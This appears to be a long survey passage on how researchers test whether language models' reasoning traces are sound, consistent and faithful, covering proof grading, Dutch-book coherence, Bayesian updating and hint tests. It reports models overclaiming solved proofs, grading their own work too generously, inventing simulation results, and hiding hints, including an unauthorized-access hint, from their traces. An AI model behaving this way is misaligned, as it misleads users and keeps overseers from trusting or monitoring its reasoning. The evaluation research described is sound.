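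Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or less out of 42, and the best, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6. The models made mostly logical errors, but they also treated crucial steps as trivial and assumed that a pattern in small cases would continue. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. When Petrov and colleagues tried language models as graders, o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points where the experts had given them 0.9.

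These low marks do not show how often a correct answer has a bad argument, because many of the attempts did not reach a correct answer. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured that more directly in *The Open Proof Corpus*. They took 112 contest problems with a final answer, kept only the solutions with the correct one, and had former olympiad contestants and finalists for national teams grade the arguments. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. The problems and grading rules were the same for both models, so comparing them is more informative than comparing results across studies.

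The graders marked each proof as correct or incorrect, under guidelines that specified which omissions were acceptable. Two graders who marked the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each was wrong about 5% of the time, since

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904 \quad \text{gives} \quad p \approx 0.05$$

That matters when the measured rate is only 8%. If graders failed sound proofs as often as they passed faulty ones, the true rate could be about 3%. But Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements between graders arose because one had overlooked an error, which suggests that the true rate was higher than the measured one.

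Scores rose quickly after that. Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored 42 a year later. Huawei also announced a perfect score in 2026. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score. RedNote said its model worked without human help and that the olympiad's organisers graded the solutions.

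*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the USAMO in 2026. Three language models graded the solutions first, and people then reviewed every one. For the three models compared in detail, the combined machine grades were within a percentage point of the final grades, but individual graders could be far too generous. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66.1%, which the reviewers cut to 47.0%. Reviewers who start from a proposed grade may be reluctant to change it, which could partly explain why the combined and final grades were so close. The Miklós Schweitzer, a Hungarian contest, offered a cleaner test in 2025, when its official jury graded one set of machine-written solutions without knowing where they came from.

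Proof grading can catch some of the faulty reasoning that checking only final answers misses, because graders award points for the argument itself. But it depends on graders noticing errors, and it covers only the finished proof. Petrov and colleagues, for example, removed the models' reasoning traces before grading.

Contests also ask for proofs only of true statements. In another test, *Beyond Benchmarks* altered results from recent papers to make them false and asked models to prove them. Any "proof" of such a statement must contain an error or a false assumption. GPT-5.4 had scored 95.2% on the USAMO, but it identified the statement as false or acknowledged having no proof only 37.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 71.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 4.5%. A model that writes excellent proofs of true statements can therefore still readily produce bad arguments when the statement is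 false.

### What training does to the steps

An obvious remedy for the faulty steps that answer-only training overlooks is to reward the steps as well. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* compares the options using GRPO, GSM8K and a model with half a billion parameters. Its step reward is the share of the model's calculations that match the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than one and a half times as long. The study measured accuracy on 1,319 problems and validity on only 45:

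| Reward in training | Correct answers (%) | Valid traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 56 |
| Answer only | 53.8 | 40 |
| Steps only | 63.7 | 22 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1 | 60 |

The step reward produced the most correct answers and the fewest valid traces. (According to the paper's abstract, steps-only training led to higher validity than answer-only training, but the paper's results show the opposite.) One likely reason for the low validity is that the reward compares numbers and does not check whether one calculation follows from another. The steps-only model often repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation, and its traces had the most contradictions.

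The evidence is thin because each reward had one training run and the gap between 40% and 22% amounts to eight traces. Even so, step rewards evidently do not guarantee better arguments.

Pham and colleagues got better results from a reward that judges what a step claims. They trained a process reward model on their labelled traces and combined it with a reward for the answer. With the answer reward alone, the average support score for the steps of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 67.7 to 63.6, although its answers improved. With both rewards, the score rose to 74.6 and the answers improved further. The effect was much smaller in larger models. An 8-billion-parameter model's score went from 78.3 to 76.1 with the answer reward alone and to 79.1 with both.

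However, Qwen3.5-27B, the language model that produced these scores, had also helped label the process reward model's training data. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning what that judge scores highly. A second judge, from a different model family, gave similar results, but another model from that family had also labelled the data.

DeepSeek instead trained *DeepSeekMath-V2* with rewards for the quality of the whole proof. Its verifier, itself a language model, gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one that is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. A verifier trained only to predict experts' scores could give a bad proof the right score while citing problems that don't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. This raised the checker's average rating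 of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's scores less accurate.

The model that writes the proofs must also grade its own work. If the verifier gives the proof a score $s$, the model gives itself $s'$, and the self-assessment has quality $m$, then the reward for a properly formatted response is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives a reward of 1. A fatally flawed proof receives 0 if the model rates it perfect, but 0.24 if the model rates it 0 and explains the flaws well. Rewarding only the answer gives no credit for admitting flaws, which may help explain why the models in Petrov and colleagues' study almost never admitted failure.

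With extensive search and self-checking, the trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the top human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the model's own grading.

The training labels are more vulnerable. In the last two rounds, an automatic system replaced human annotators, and it labelled a proof fully correct if repeated checks found no confirmed problem. If the verifier consistently misses a kind of error, the system will label proofs with that error as correct, and the next verifier will learn to miss it too. DeepSeek found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

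### Which faults count against the inference

Under the strict definition, one invalid step makes a whole trace invalid. A more useful test of whether a trace reaches its answer by sound inference is to remove the faulty step and check whether the remaining steps still establish the answer.

| What the trace does | Does the fault count against the inference to the answer? |
|---|---|
| Calls 36 a prime number, then correctly calculates 36 − 10 = 26 | No, because the answer never uses the false claim |
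| Writes 36 − 10 = 24, corrects it to 26 and continues from 26 | No, because the trace withdraws the error before relying on it |
| Finds 15% of 80 by writing 80 × 0.2 = 12 | Yes, because nothing else supports the answer |
| Rules out odd $k$ in the USAMO problem and concludes that every even $k$ works | Yes, because the main part of the proof is missing |

The percentage example comes from Advani. The answer is right, but the trace uses the wrong multiplier and also gets the product wrong, since 80 × 0.2 is 16. The flaw in the USAMO example is harder to catch because every statement in it is true, so only a judge who asks for justification would fail it.

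None of the four prevalence studies sorts faults in this way. Rubrics for proofs come closer because they separate minor omissions from gaps that invalidate the argument. Dekoninck and colleagues' range of 8% to almost 30% is therefore a better guide to unsound inference than the 51.8% from Omni-MATH, at least for models from 2025. The rate can be much lower. In the physics study, 24 of the 154 correct answers came with a false step, but only two lacked a valid argument.

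Even harmless slips are relevant to reliability, because a slip that leaves the answer correct with one set of numbers may make it wrong with another. Gull and colleagues gave each model 15 versions of every engineering problem, each with different values. The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b got 81% of final answers right overall, but it got all 15 versions right for only 31% of the problems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 99% of final answers right, and all 15 versions right for 90% of the problems.

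## Checking whether answers to related questions agree

Gull and colleagues needed a correct answer for each of their 15 versions of an engineering problem. An evaluator can manage without correct answers by asking questions whose answers constrain one another. If a model answers yes to both "Is A south of B?" and "Is B south of A?", at least one answer is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Consistent answers show even less, because a model can get the order of the two places backwards both times without contradicting itself.

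### Asking a comparison in both directions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions. One pair was about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places so far apart, and wrongly answered no. Each trace is plausible on its own. Over 200 samples of each question, the model answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

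The questions cover places, people, films, books, songs and news articles, mostly obscure ones. Each model answered every question 10 times, giving 20 answers per pair of questions. The team flagged a pair if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no. A model counted as having a lean if it favoured one answer by at least five percentage points across all questions of the same type, such as those asking which of two books is shorter.

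These conditions mention accuracy, but an evaluator could apply them without knowing any correct answers. Let $a$ be the accuracy on the question whose correct answer is no, and $b$ the accuracy on the other. If every answer is yes or no, the number of no answers is

$$10a + 10(1 - b) = 10\,(1 + a - b)$$

which reaches 15 when $a - b = 0.5$. The first condition therefore amounts to giving the same answer at least 15 times out of 20, when a consistent model would give it 10 times.

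| Model | Flagged pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04 |

The reasoning models contradicted themselves less, but Claude with a 1,024-token budget had the lowest rate partly because it declined to answer some questions. It declined at least once on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% when it had 64,000 tokens. With the larger budget, it sometimes wrote a longer trace and invented a reason to answer yes or no.

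The most obvious objection is that some questions are ambiguous, so a person could reasonably answer no to both. This was a serious problem in early versions of the dataset, where the rates ran from 3.2% to 19.6%. The team tightened its filter over five rounds. One researcher then checked a sample of the remaining pairs by hand and judged about 2% ambiguous, or roughly 97 pairs in the full set. Ambiguity could in principle account for all 18 of DeepSeek-R1's flagged pairs and all seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but not for GPT-4o-mini's 652.

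Two further experiments gave similar results. When models could answer "N/A", GPT-4o-mini's rate of self-contradiction fell only to 12.81%, while ChatGPT-4o's fell from 0.49% to 0.06%. A new set of geographical questions compared the latitudes of places with nearly the same longitude, or the longitudes of places with nearly the same latitude, which rules out the explanation that the places are too far apart. GPT-4o-mini still contradicted itself on 9.06% of those pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did so on none.

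Arcuschin and colleagues think that the wording of a question often makes models lean towards yes or no, and that the models then write a trace to justify the answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the first claim. In English, the models it tested leaned towards "no" whether they were asked if they agreed or disagreed with a statement.

The second half is harder to establish, because reversing a question might change which facts a model recalls. A trace that gives the wrong release date for a film could accurately record what the model recalled. In the eight models with enough flagged pairs to compare, a median of 52% of those pairs differed only in the facts cited. Different recall can't explain the median of 18% in which the model cited the same facts both times but changed its argument, as Gemini did with the river. These percentages are rough, because a language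 model sorted the pairs and agreed only moderately with a second judge.

### Changing the content and keeping the logic

Besides reversing the order of the names, a test can change what an argument is about while keeping its logical form. The verdict should stay the same, because whether a conclusion follows depends only on the form. People tend to accept or reject an argument based on whether its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call belief bias.

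Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give two examples of arguments whose validity doesn't match how believable their conclusions are. In the first, all things that have fins live in the desert, and dolphins have fins, so dolphins live in the desert. This is valid, although the conclusion is absurd. In the second, all flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same form would prove that dogs are flowers because they need water too.

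To measure the bias, an evaluator compares a model's accuracy when belief and logic agree with its accuracy when they conflict. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found an average gap of 10.8 percentage points across 14 models, but the average hides a wide spread:

| Model | Accuracy when belief agrees with logic (%) | Accuracy when they conflict (%) |
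|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 |

The best models had almost no bias left by late 2025, but training a model to write long traces doesn't guarantee low bias. Qwen3-Next Thinking had a 28-point gap.

Maraia and colleagues tested whether writing out the reasoning helps smaller models. Their score multiplies overall accuracy by one minus the gap in accuracy between problems where belief agrees with logic and problems where it doesn't. A model that gets 90% of the first kind right and 60% of the second has an overall accuracy of 75% and a gap of 0.3, so it scores 52.5%. Writing out the reasoning raised the score of Qwen-2.5-7B from 50.8% to 81.7% and that of Gemma-2-9B from 51.8% to 69.9%, but Mistral-7B only went from 30.2% to 34.3%. The traces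 evidently helped the first two models considerably but didn't remove the bias.

The team also tried to remove it from inside the network by training small add-on networks to push a model's activations towards those it has when letters replace the nouns ("All A are B"). This raised the average score of six models from 58.1% to 97.0%. The add-ons were trained on labelled examples of the same 24 logical forms used in the test, so some of the gain may come from learning those forms.

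Checking a trace for its first false step can miss errors caused by belief bias. Suppose a trace rejects the dolphin argument because dolphins live in the sea. That statement is true, so a judge who looks only for false claims will accept the step. The error is using a fact from outside the argument to decide whether the conclusion follows from the premises. An LLM judge with the same bias might even agree with the rejection.

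### Sampling the same question many times

The easiest related question to write is a repeat of the original. Language models choose tokens partly at random, so a second attempt can use different reasoning and reach a different answer. In majority voting, usually called self-consistency, a program samples several traces and takes the most common final answer. It ignores everything in the traces before that answer.

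If each of five samples is right with probability $p$, at least three of them are right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

For $p = 0.7$ this is about 0.84, so voting helps. If the model gets a harder question right only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the vote is right 32% of the time with five samples and about 2% of the time with 101. More samples make the vote settle on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. Near-unanimous agreement therefore shows that the model's answers are concentrated on one value, which may be wrong. For example, a misreading could make 95 of 100 traces give the same wrong number.

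*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K in which Weng earns \$12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes. A single trace correctly gave \$10. Five traces gave \$10, \$12, \$12, \$12 and \$10, so taking the majority vote changed the right answer to a wrong one. Mehta attributes the error to rounding, but \$12 is also what Weng would earn for a full hour.

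Mehta tested four models on 100 GSM8K problems with one, five and 20 traces per problem. Each model also answered the problems with no working, and Mehta recorded how often these answers differed from those at the end of the traces. Mehta calls a trace faithful if the two answers differ, arguing that the reasoning must then have changed the answer.

| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 traces (%) | Traces whose answer differed from the direct one (%) |
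|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78, 90, 86 | 54, 51, 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78, 74, 74 | 27, 89, 66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81, 86, 83 | 26, 21, 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98, 99, 98 | 44, 48, 54 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain with five traces was statistically significant. Mehta attributes Claude's figures to "overthinking", in which extra deliberation makes the model abandon good first answers. This can't be right, because the five traces are sampled separately, without access to one another. Drawing more of them should not change the average score per trace, except by chance. A jump from 27% to 89% is far too large to be chance, so something else must have changed between the runs, perhaps how the program extracted the answers.

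The score is also a poor measure of faithfulness. A model that can do an easy sum without writing out the steps scores zero, even if the steps it writes are correct. The study supports only a modest claim about accuracy, that voting over five traces helped one model on easy problems and had no clear effect on three others.

### Probabilities and guaranteed losses

Unlike yes-or-no answers, probabilities can contradict each other to different degrees. In the bakery example, the model gave a probability of 0.9 that the bakery had 30 rolls and 0.3 that it didn't. Suppose someone could sell the model a ticket on each statement, priced at the probability it gave, that pays 1 if the statement is true. The seller would collect 1.2 for the two tickets and pay out exactly 1, because exactly one of the statements is true. A set of bets that makes money in every possible outcome is called a Dutch book.

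The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that the probabilities stated for a finite list of events are coherent, meaning they agree with at least one probability distribution, if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. If the stated probabilities come from a distribution, every bet at those prices has an expected profit of zero under it, so no combination of bets can make a profit in every outcome. The other direction makes the theorem useful for testing. In *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews points out that if no Dutch book exists, no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent.

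Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned the theorem into a measurement. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. A bet of size $b_i$ costs $b_i p_i$ and pays $b_i$ if the event happens. A negative $b_i$ is a bet against the event. The arbitrage profit is the most that a bettor can guarantee when the sizes of the bets add up to at most 1:

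$$\ell_\infty(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The minimum is the bettor's payoff in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the highest such payoff across the available bets. A computer can solve this quickly as a linear program.

In one example, a model had to forecast a stock's next-day return, measured in units of the stock's usual daily variation. It gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1. Since these ranges don't overlap, the probability of a return between −1 and 1 should be 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167.

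The bettor bets a third of a unit on each of the narrow ranges and a third against the wide one. The first two bets cost 0.7833/3 and the third brings in 0.8167/3, which leaves the bettor ahead by

$$\frac{0.8167 - 0.4000 - 0.3833}{3} = \frac{0.0334}{3} \approx 0.01113$$

If the return falls in either narrow range, the bettor wins a third of a unit on that range and owes a third on the wide one. If it falls outside both, neither side owes anything. The bettor keeps the 0.01113 in every case.

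The profit also equals the size of the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent, where size means the largest change to any single probability. Here, raising both narrow probabilities by 0.01113 and lowering the wide one by the same amount makes the narrow ones add up to the wide one.

### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked the model about all 14 events that can be built from them, such as "below −1" or "not between 0 and 1". They did this for 100 pairs of a stock and a date, and put each question in a separate conversation, as if different users had asked.

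All 15 models were incoherent, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The average profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were typically about 0.2 percentage points from a coherent set, and Mistral's were about 20 points away.

Accuracy, measured by the Brier score, varied much less. This score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.1966 and 0.2157, but the two rankings were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

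Part of this correlation follows from how the Brier score works. For any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a better average score whatever happens, so incoherence always reduces accuracy somewhat. The models were also all tested on one task, and a few of them may have seen the actual returns in training, which would distort their accuracy scores. The correlation is a reason to suspect a very incoherent forecaster, but checking coherence doesn't replace checking forecasts against outcomes.

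The team then used GPT-OSS-120B to find out what makes forecasts less coherent. They added a short note from the person asking, which should have made no difference. Most of the seven notes increased the profit significantly, and the worst increased it about tenfold. The most damaging were a statement that the person's gut feeling was "around 70%" and a remark that they felt optimistic. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had an effect. The model probably shifts every answer towards the number in the note. If it shifts the probabilities of both an event and its opposite towards 0.7, the two add up to more than 1.

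Useful information didn't always make the forecasts more coherent. A count of how often past returns had fallen in each range helped, but instructions to work from such counts made the forecasts much less coherent, as did a relevant news headline. Questions that linked two stocks or two days also made the forecasts less coherent, even when the number of questions stayed the same.

Repeating the questions helped little. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers on all five attempts 95% of the time, so averaging the answers mostly reproduced the same incoherent numbers. Majority voting has the same problem when attempts share an error. Asking about all 14 events in one message worked far better, leaving almost no incoherence beyond rounding.

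Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions about politics, economics and films. They tested three models on 30 groups of related forecasts. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, most groups allowed a Dutch book. When they asked all the questions in one conversation, only 10% of groups did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only one group did for Gemma-4-31B.

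This improvement may occur because a model that can see the earlier questions thinks about the whole problem and answers all of them better, or because it simply subtracts its first answer from 1 to get the second. The answers add up correctly in both cases, so agreement within one conversation is weaker evidence of a settled view than agreement across several.

### Revising an answer when evidence arrives

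A model can also contradict itself over time, by failing to change its answer as much as new evidence requires. Bayes' rule fixes the right amount. If $P(\theta)$ is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence $y$ arrives, its probability afterwards is

$$P(\theta \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(y \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

Suppose a protein is equally likely to belong to class A or class B, and a test is positive for 80% of class A proteins and 20% of class B proteins. One positive result raises the probability of class A from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second, independent positive result raises it to about 0.94.

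Filbry and colleagues tested this in an invented world of eight protein classes and six experiments. They gave the model every probability it needed, so the exact answer could be calculated. They also had models play Twenty Questions about animals. No correct probabilities exist for that game, so they checked whether a model's beliefs after several answers matched what Bayes' rule gives when applied to the model's own judgements of each answer. This tests only consistency, so a model with mistaken ideas about animals could pass.

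Models that had to answer immediately did badly on both the protein task and Twenty Questions. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a program following Bayes' rule did. With reasoning switched on, the models worked out the protein probabilities almost exactly, and Gemma-4-31B matched the program throughout. Their remaining mistakes on the protein task were arithmetic errors. In Twenty Questions, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. In this case the trace appears to contain sound reasoning that improves the answers, because the models set up Bayes' rule correctly and did much better than they did without writing anything.

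A harder version of the protein world had no exact formula, so solving it required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but it made up results and wrote as though it had run a simulation. When the team gave it a tool for running Python, it wrote a working simulation, and its results matched the program's. Coherence tests might never catch the invented results, because made-up probabilities can also add up to 1.

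*DERELAB* (2026) tests how models respond to evidence stated in words. It gives a model a conclusion that holds by default, then a fact that weakens it. It asks in separate questions whether the conclusion still stands and whether the new fact weakened it. Because a model might use its first answer to work out the second, the study repeated the test on six models with the questions in the opposite order. The bias towards keeping the original conclusion was at least as large in all six. However, some models became worse at identifying the effect of the new fact when that question came first. They had apparently been inferring it from their earlier answer, and the same problem makes coherence within a conversation hard to interpret.

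### Coherence, accuracy and belief

Coherence places no limit on how wrong a forecaster can be. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. They assign probability 1 to every event that includes that outcome and 0 to every other event. These probabilities are coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against them, but the forecasts are hopeless.

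Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the claims they give a probability of 0.7 turn out to be true. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model is perfectly calibrated if it gets 60% of its answers right and gives each one a confidence of 0.6. The model would still be incoherent if it gave 0.6 to two mutually exclusive answers.

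It is also unclear whether a stated probability is a belief. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared two ways of getting a probability from Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning switched off, which were asking for a number and measuring how likely the model was to begin its reply with "yes". For 480 statements, the team asked both whether a label applied to a text and whether it didn't. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by an average of 0.122 when the model stated them and 0.293 when the team measured them from the first word.

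The two methods also erred in opposite directions, with the stated probabilities tending to add up to more than 1 and the first-word probabilities to less than 1. By the first-word method, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, much like the models that answered no to both of Arcuschin and colleagues' questions. If the two methods give opposite results about whether the model accepts or rejects statements too readily, at least one of them is not measuring what the model believes, assuming it has a belief about the matter.

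A third method is to sample many answers and treat the share that agree as the model's confidence. Matta and colleagues did this with 16 samples per question for a Qwen reasoning model. They state that the method assumes random variation in what a model writes reflects its uncertainty about the world, which may not be true. An incoherent result could therefore come from the model's beliefs or from the method.

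They still preferred sampling, because the stated probabilities were nearly all close to 1. Such numbers can look coherent simply because $1 \times 1 = 1$, which satisfies the rule that the probability of two things both being true equals the probability of the first times that of the second given the first. Other checks did show incoherence. When the 16 samples contained several different answers to one question, the model gave each a probability close to 1, and the sum of these probabilities differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

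Their most striking result with sampling should be read with more caution. They asked the model two-part questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, then told it who the director was and asked only for the birthplace. Its confidence fell in 31% of cases, which they count as a violation of probability theory because the second question is easier. But a coherent person should also become less confident about the birthplace if they were wrongly sure that the film was by a director whose birthplace they know well, and then learn that it is by someone more obscure. Some of the 31% may be cases like this.

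### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can reward consistency directly, since a program can check it without an answer key. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that they should. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time, so it can't penalise a contradiction between two answers that each look fine. Their proposal adds a term that scores groups of related answers together. In its simplest form, training maximises

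$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ measures how well the model with parameters $\theta$ does on tasks with known answers, $\phi$ is 0 for a consistent group and −1 for an inconsistent one, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts.

Pres and colleagues keep the first term because consistency alone has trivial solutions. For questions about which of two places is further south, a model could learn to treat whichever name comes first in the alphabet as the southern one. Its answers would stay consistent when the names were swapped, and also across three places, because alphabetical order has no cycles. The model could write a fluent trace for every answer, even though none of the answers depended on geography.

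Even with the first term, a penalty for disagreement doesn't specify which answer should change. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which training for consistency made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. Andrews cites work in which rewarding forecasts for matching real outcomes also made them more coherent, although the training didn't reward coherence. Coherence that arises this way is better evidence about a model's inference than coherence that training rewarded directly.

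An evaluator who knows what the training rewarded can look for contradictions that the training didn't target. If developers penalised a model when its probabilities for a statement and its negation didn't add up to 1, the evaluator could test its probabilities for unions of events, or reverse the order of the questions. These tests would catch a model that had learned only the one rule, but not the alphabetical geographer, whose answers agree with each other whatever the order of the questions. To catch that model, the evaluator would have to check its answers against a map.

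## Testing whether the trace mentions what changed the answer

The alphabetical geographer could write a sensible trace about latitude for every answer and never mention the alphabet. Checking its answers against a map would show that many are wrong, but not why. Evaluators rarely know what produced an answer, so they usually have nothing to compare the trace with. The hint test introduces a known cause and checks whether the trace mentions it.

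The test goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by an authority, or worked examples with a pattern in the position of their answers. These features changed the models' answers, but the traces never mentioned them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result counts against the simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the trace.

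Later studies mostly use multiple-choice questions and take four steps:

1. Ask the plain question and record the answer, say A.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to another option, say C.
3. Keep the question only if the answer moves to C. If the model stays with A or moves to B, nothing suggests that it followed the cue.
4. Check whether the trace gives the cue as a reason, using a keyword search, an LLM judge or a human reader.

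The score is the share of kept traces that pass the last step. Some answer switches are unrelated to the cue. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that models switched answers about 1% to 5% of the time because of randomness and sensitivity to wording, so they used only cues that caused more switches than that.

### The scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1

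The best-known results are in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They added six kinds of hint to questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects. The hints included a statement that a Stanford professor favoured an option, fake metadata containing the answer, code that seemed to come from the grading program, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there.

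On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. For the type of hint that included the unauthorized access, Claude's rate was higher, at 41% to R1's 19%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The team's score corrects for switches that would have happened without the hint. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, write it as

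$$\min\left(\frac{s}{\alpha},\ 1\right)$$

where $s$ is the share of the kept traces that mention the hint and $\alpha$ adjusts for chance. The correction assumes that chance switches land evenly on the available options. Suppose each question has $n$ options, and the model moves to the hinted option on a share $p$ of the questions and to some other new option on a share $q$. There are $n-2$ of those other options, so chance should send about $q/(n-2)$ of the answers to the hinted one as well. The share of switches that the hint caused is then

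$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 300 questions and to one of the other two new options on 60, an average of 30 for each. Chance would then explain 30 of the 300 switches to the hinted option, so $\alpha = 0.9$. If 81 of those 300 traces mention the hint, the raw share is 0.27 and the corrected score is 0.27/0.9 = 0.30. This is the same as dividing 81 by 270, which excludes the 30 switches attributed to chance.

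Anthropic also tested whether training makes a model more likely to mention hints it used. Rewarding correct answers on hard mathematics and coding problems at first considerably raised an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores for mentioning hints, but they levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. For instance, when a hint pointed to fish as a cause of cancer, the model wrote a long argument for that answer. The reward depended only on the answer, so mentioning the hint did not increase it.

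*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) examines where in training the omissions arise. It tested OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. After training on example traces, OLMo-3 followed the most hints but also mentioned them most openly. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hinted answer was different, and gave the hinted answer anyway. After the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse responses, it followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it was more likely to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. Reinforcement learning did not reverse this change. The result covers one family of models, so other training recipes may have different effects.

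### Twelve open models and three ways of judging them

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used explained almost none of the variation.

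DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a different judge could all have contributed. The hint about unauthorized access, for example, now included an instruction to use the information.

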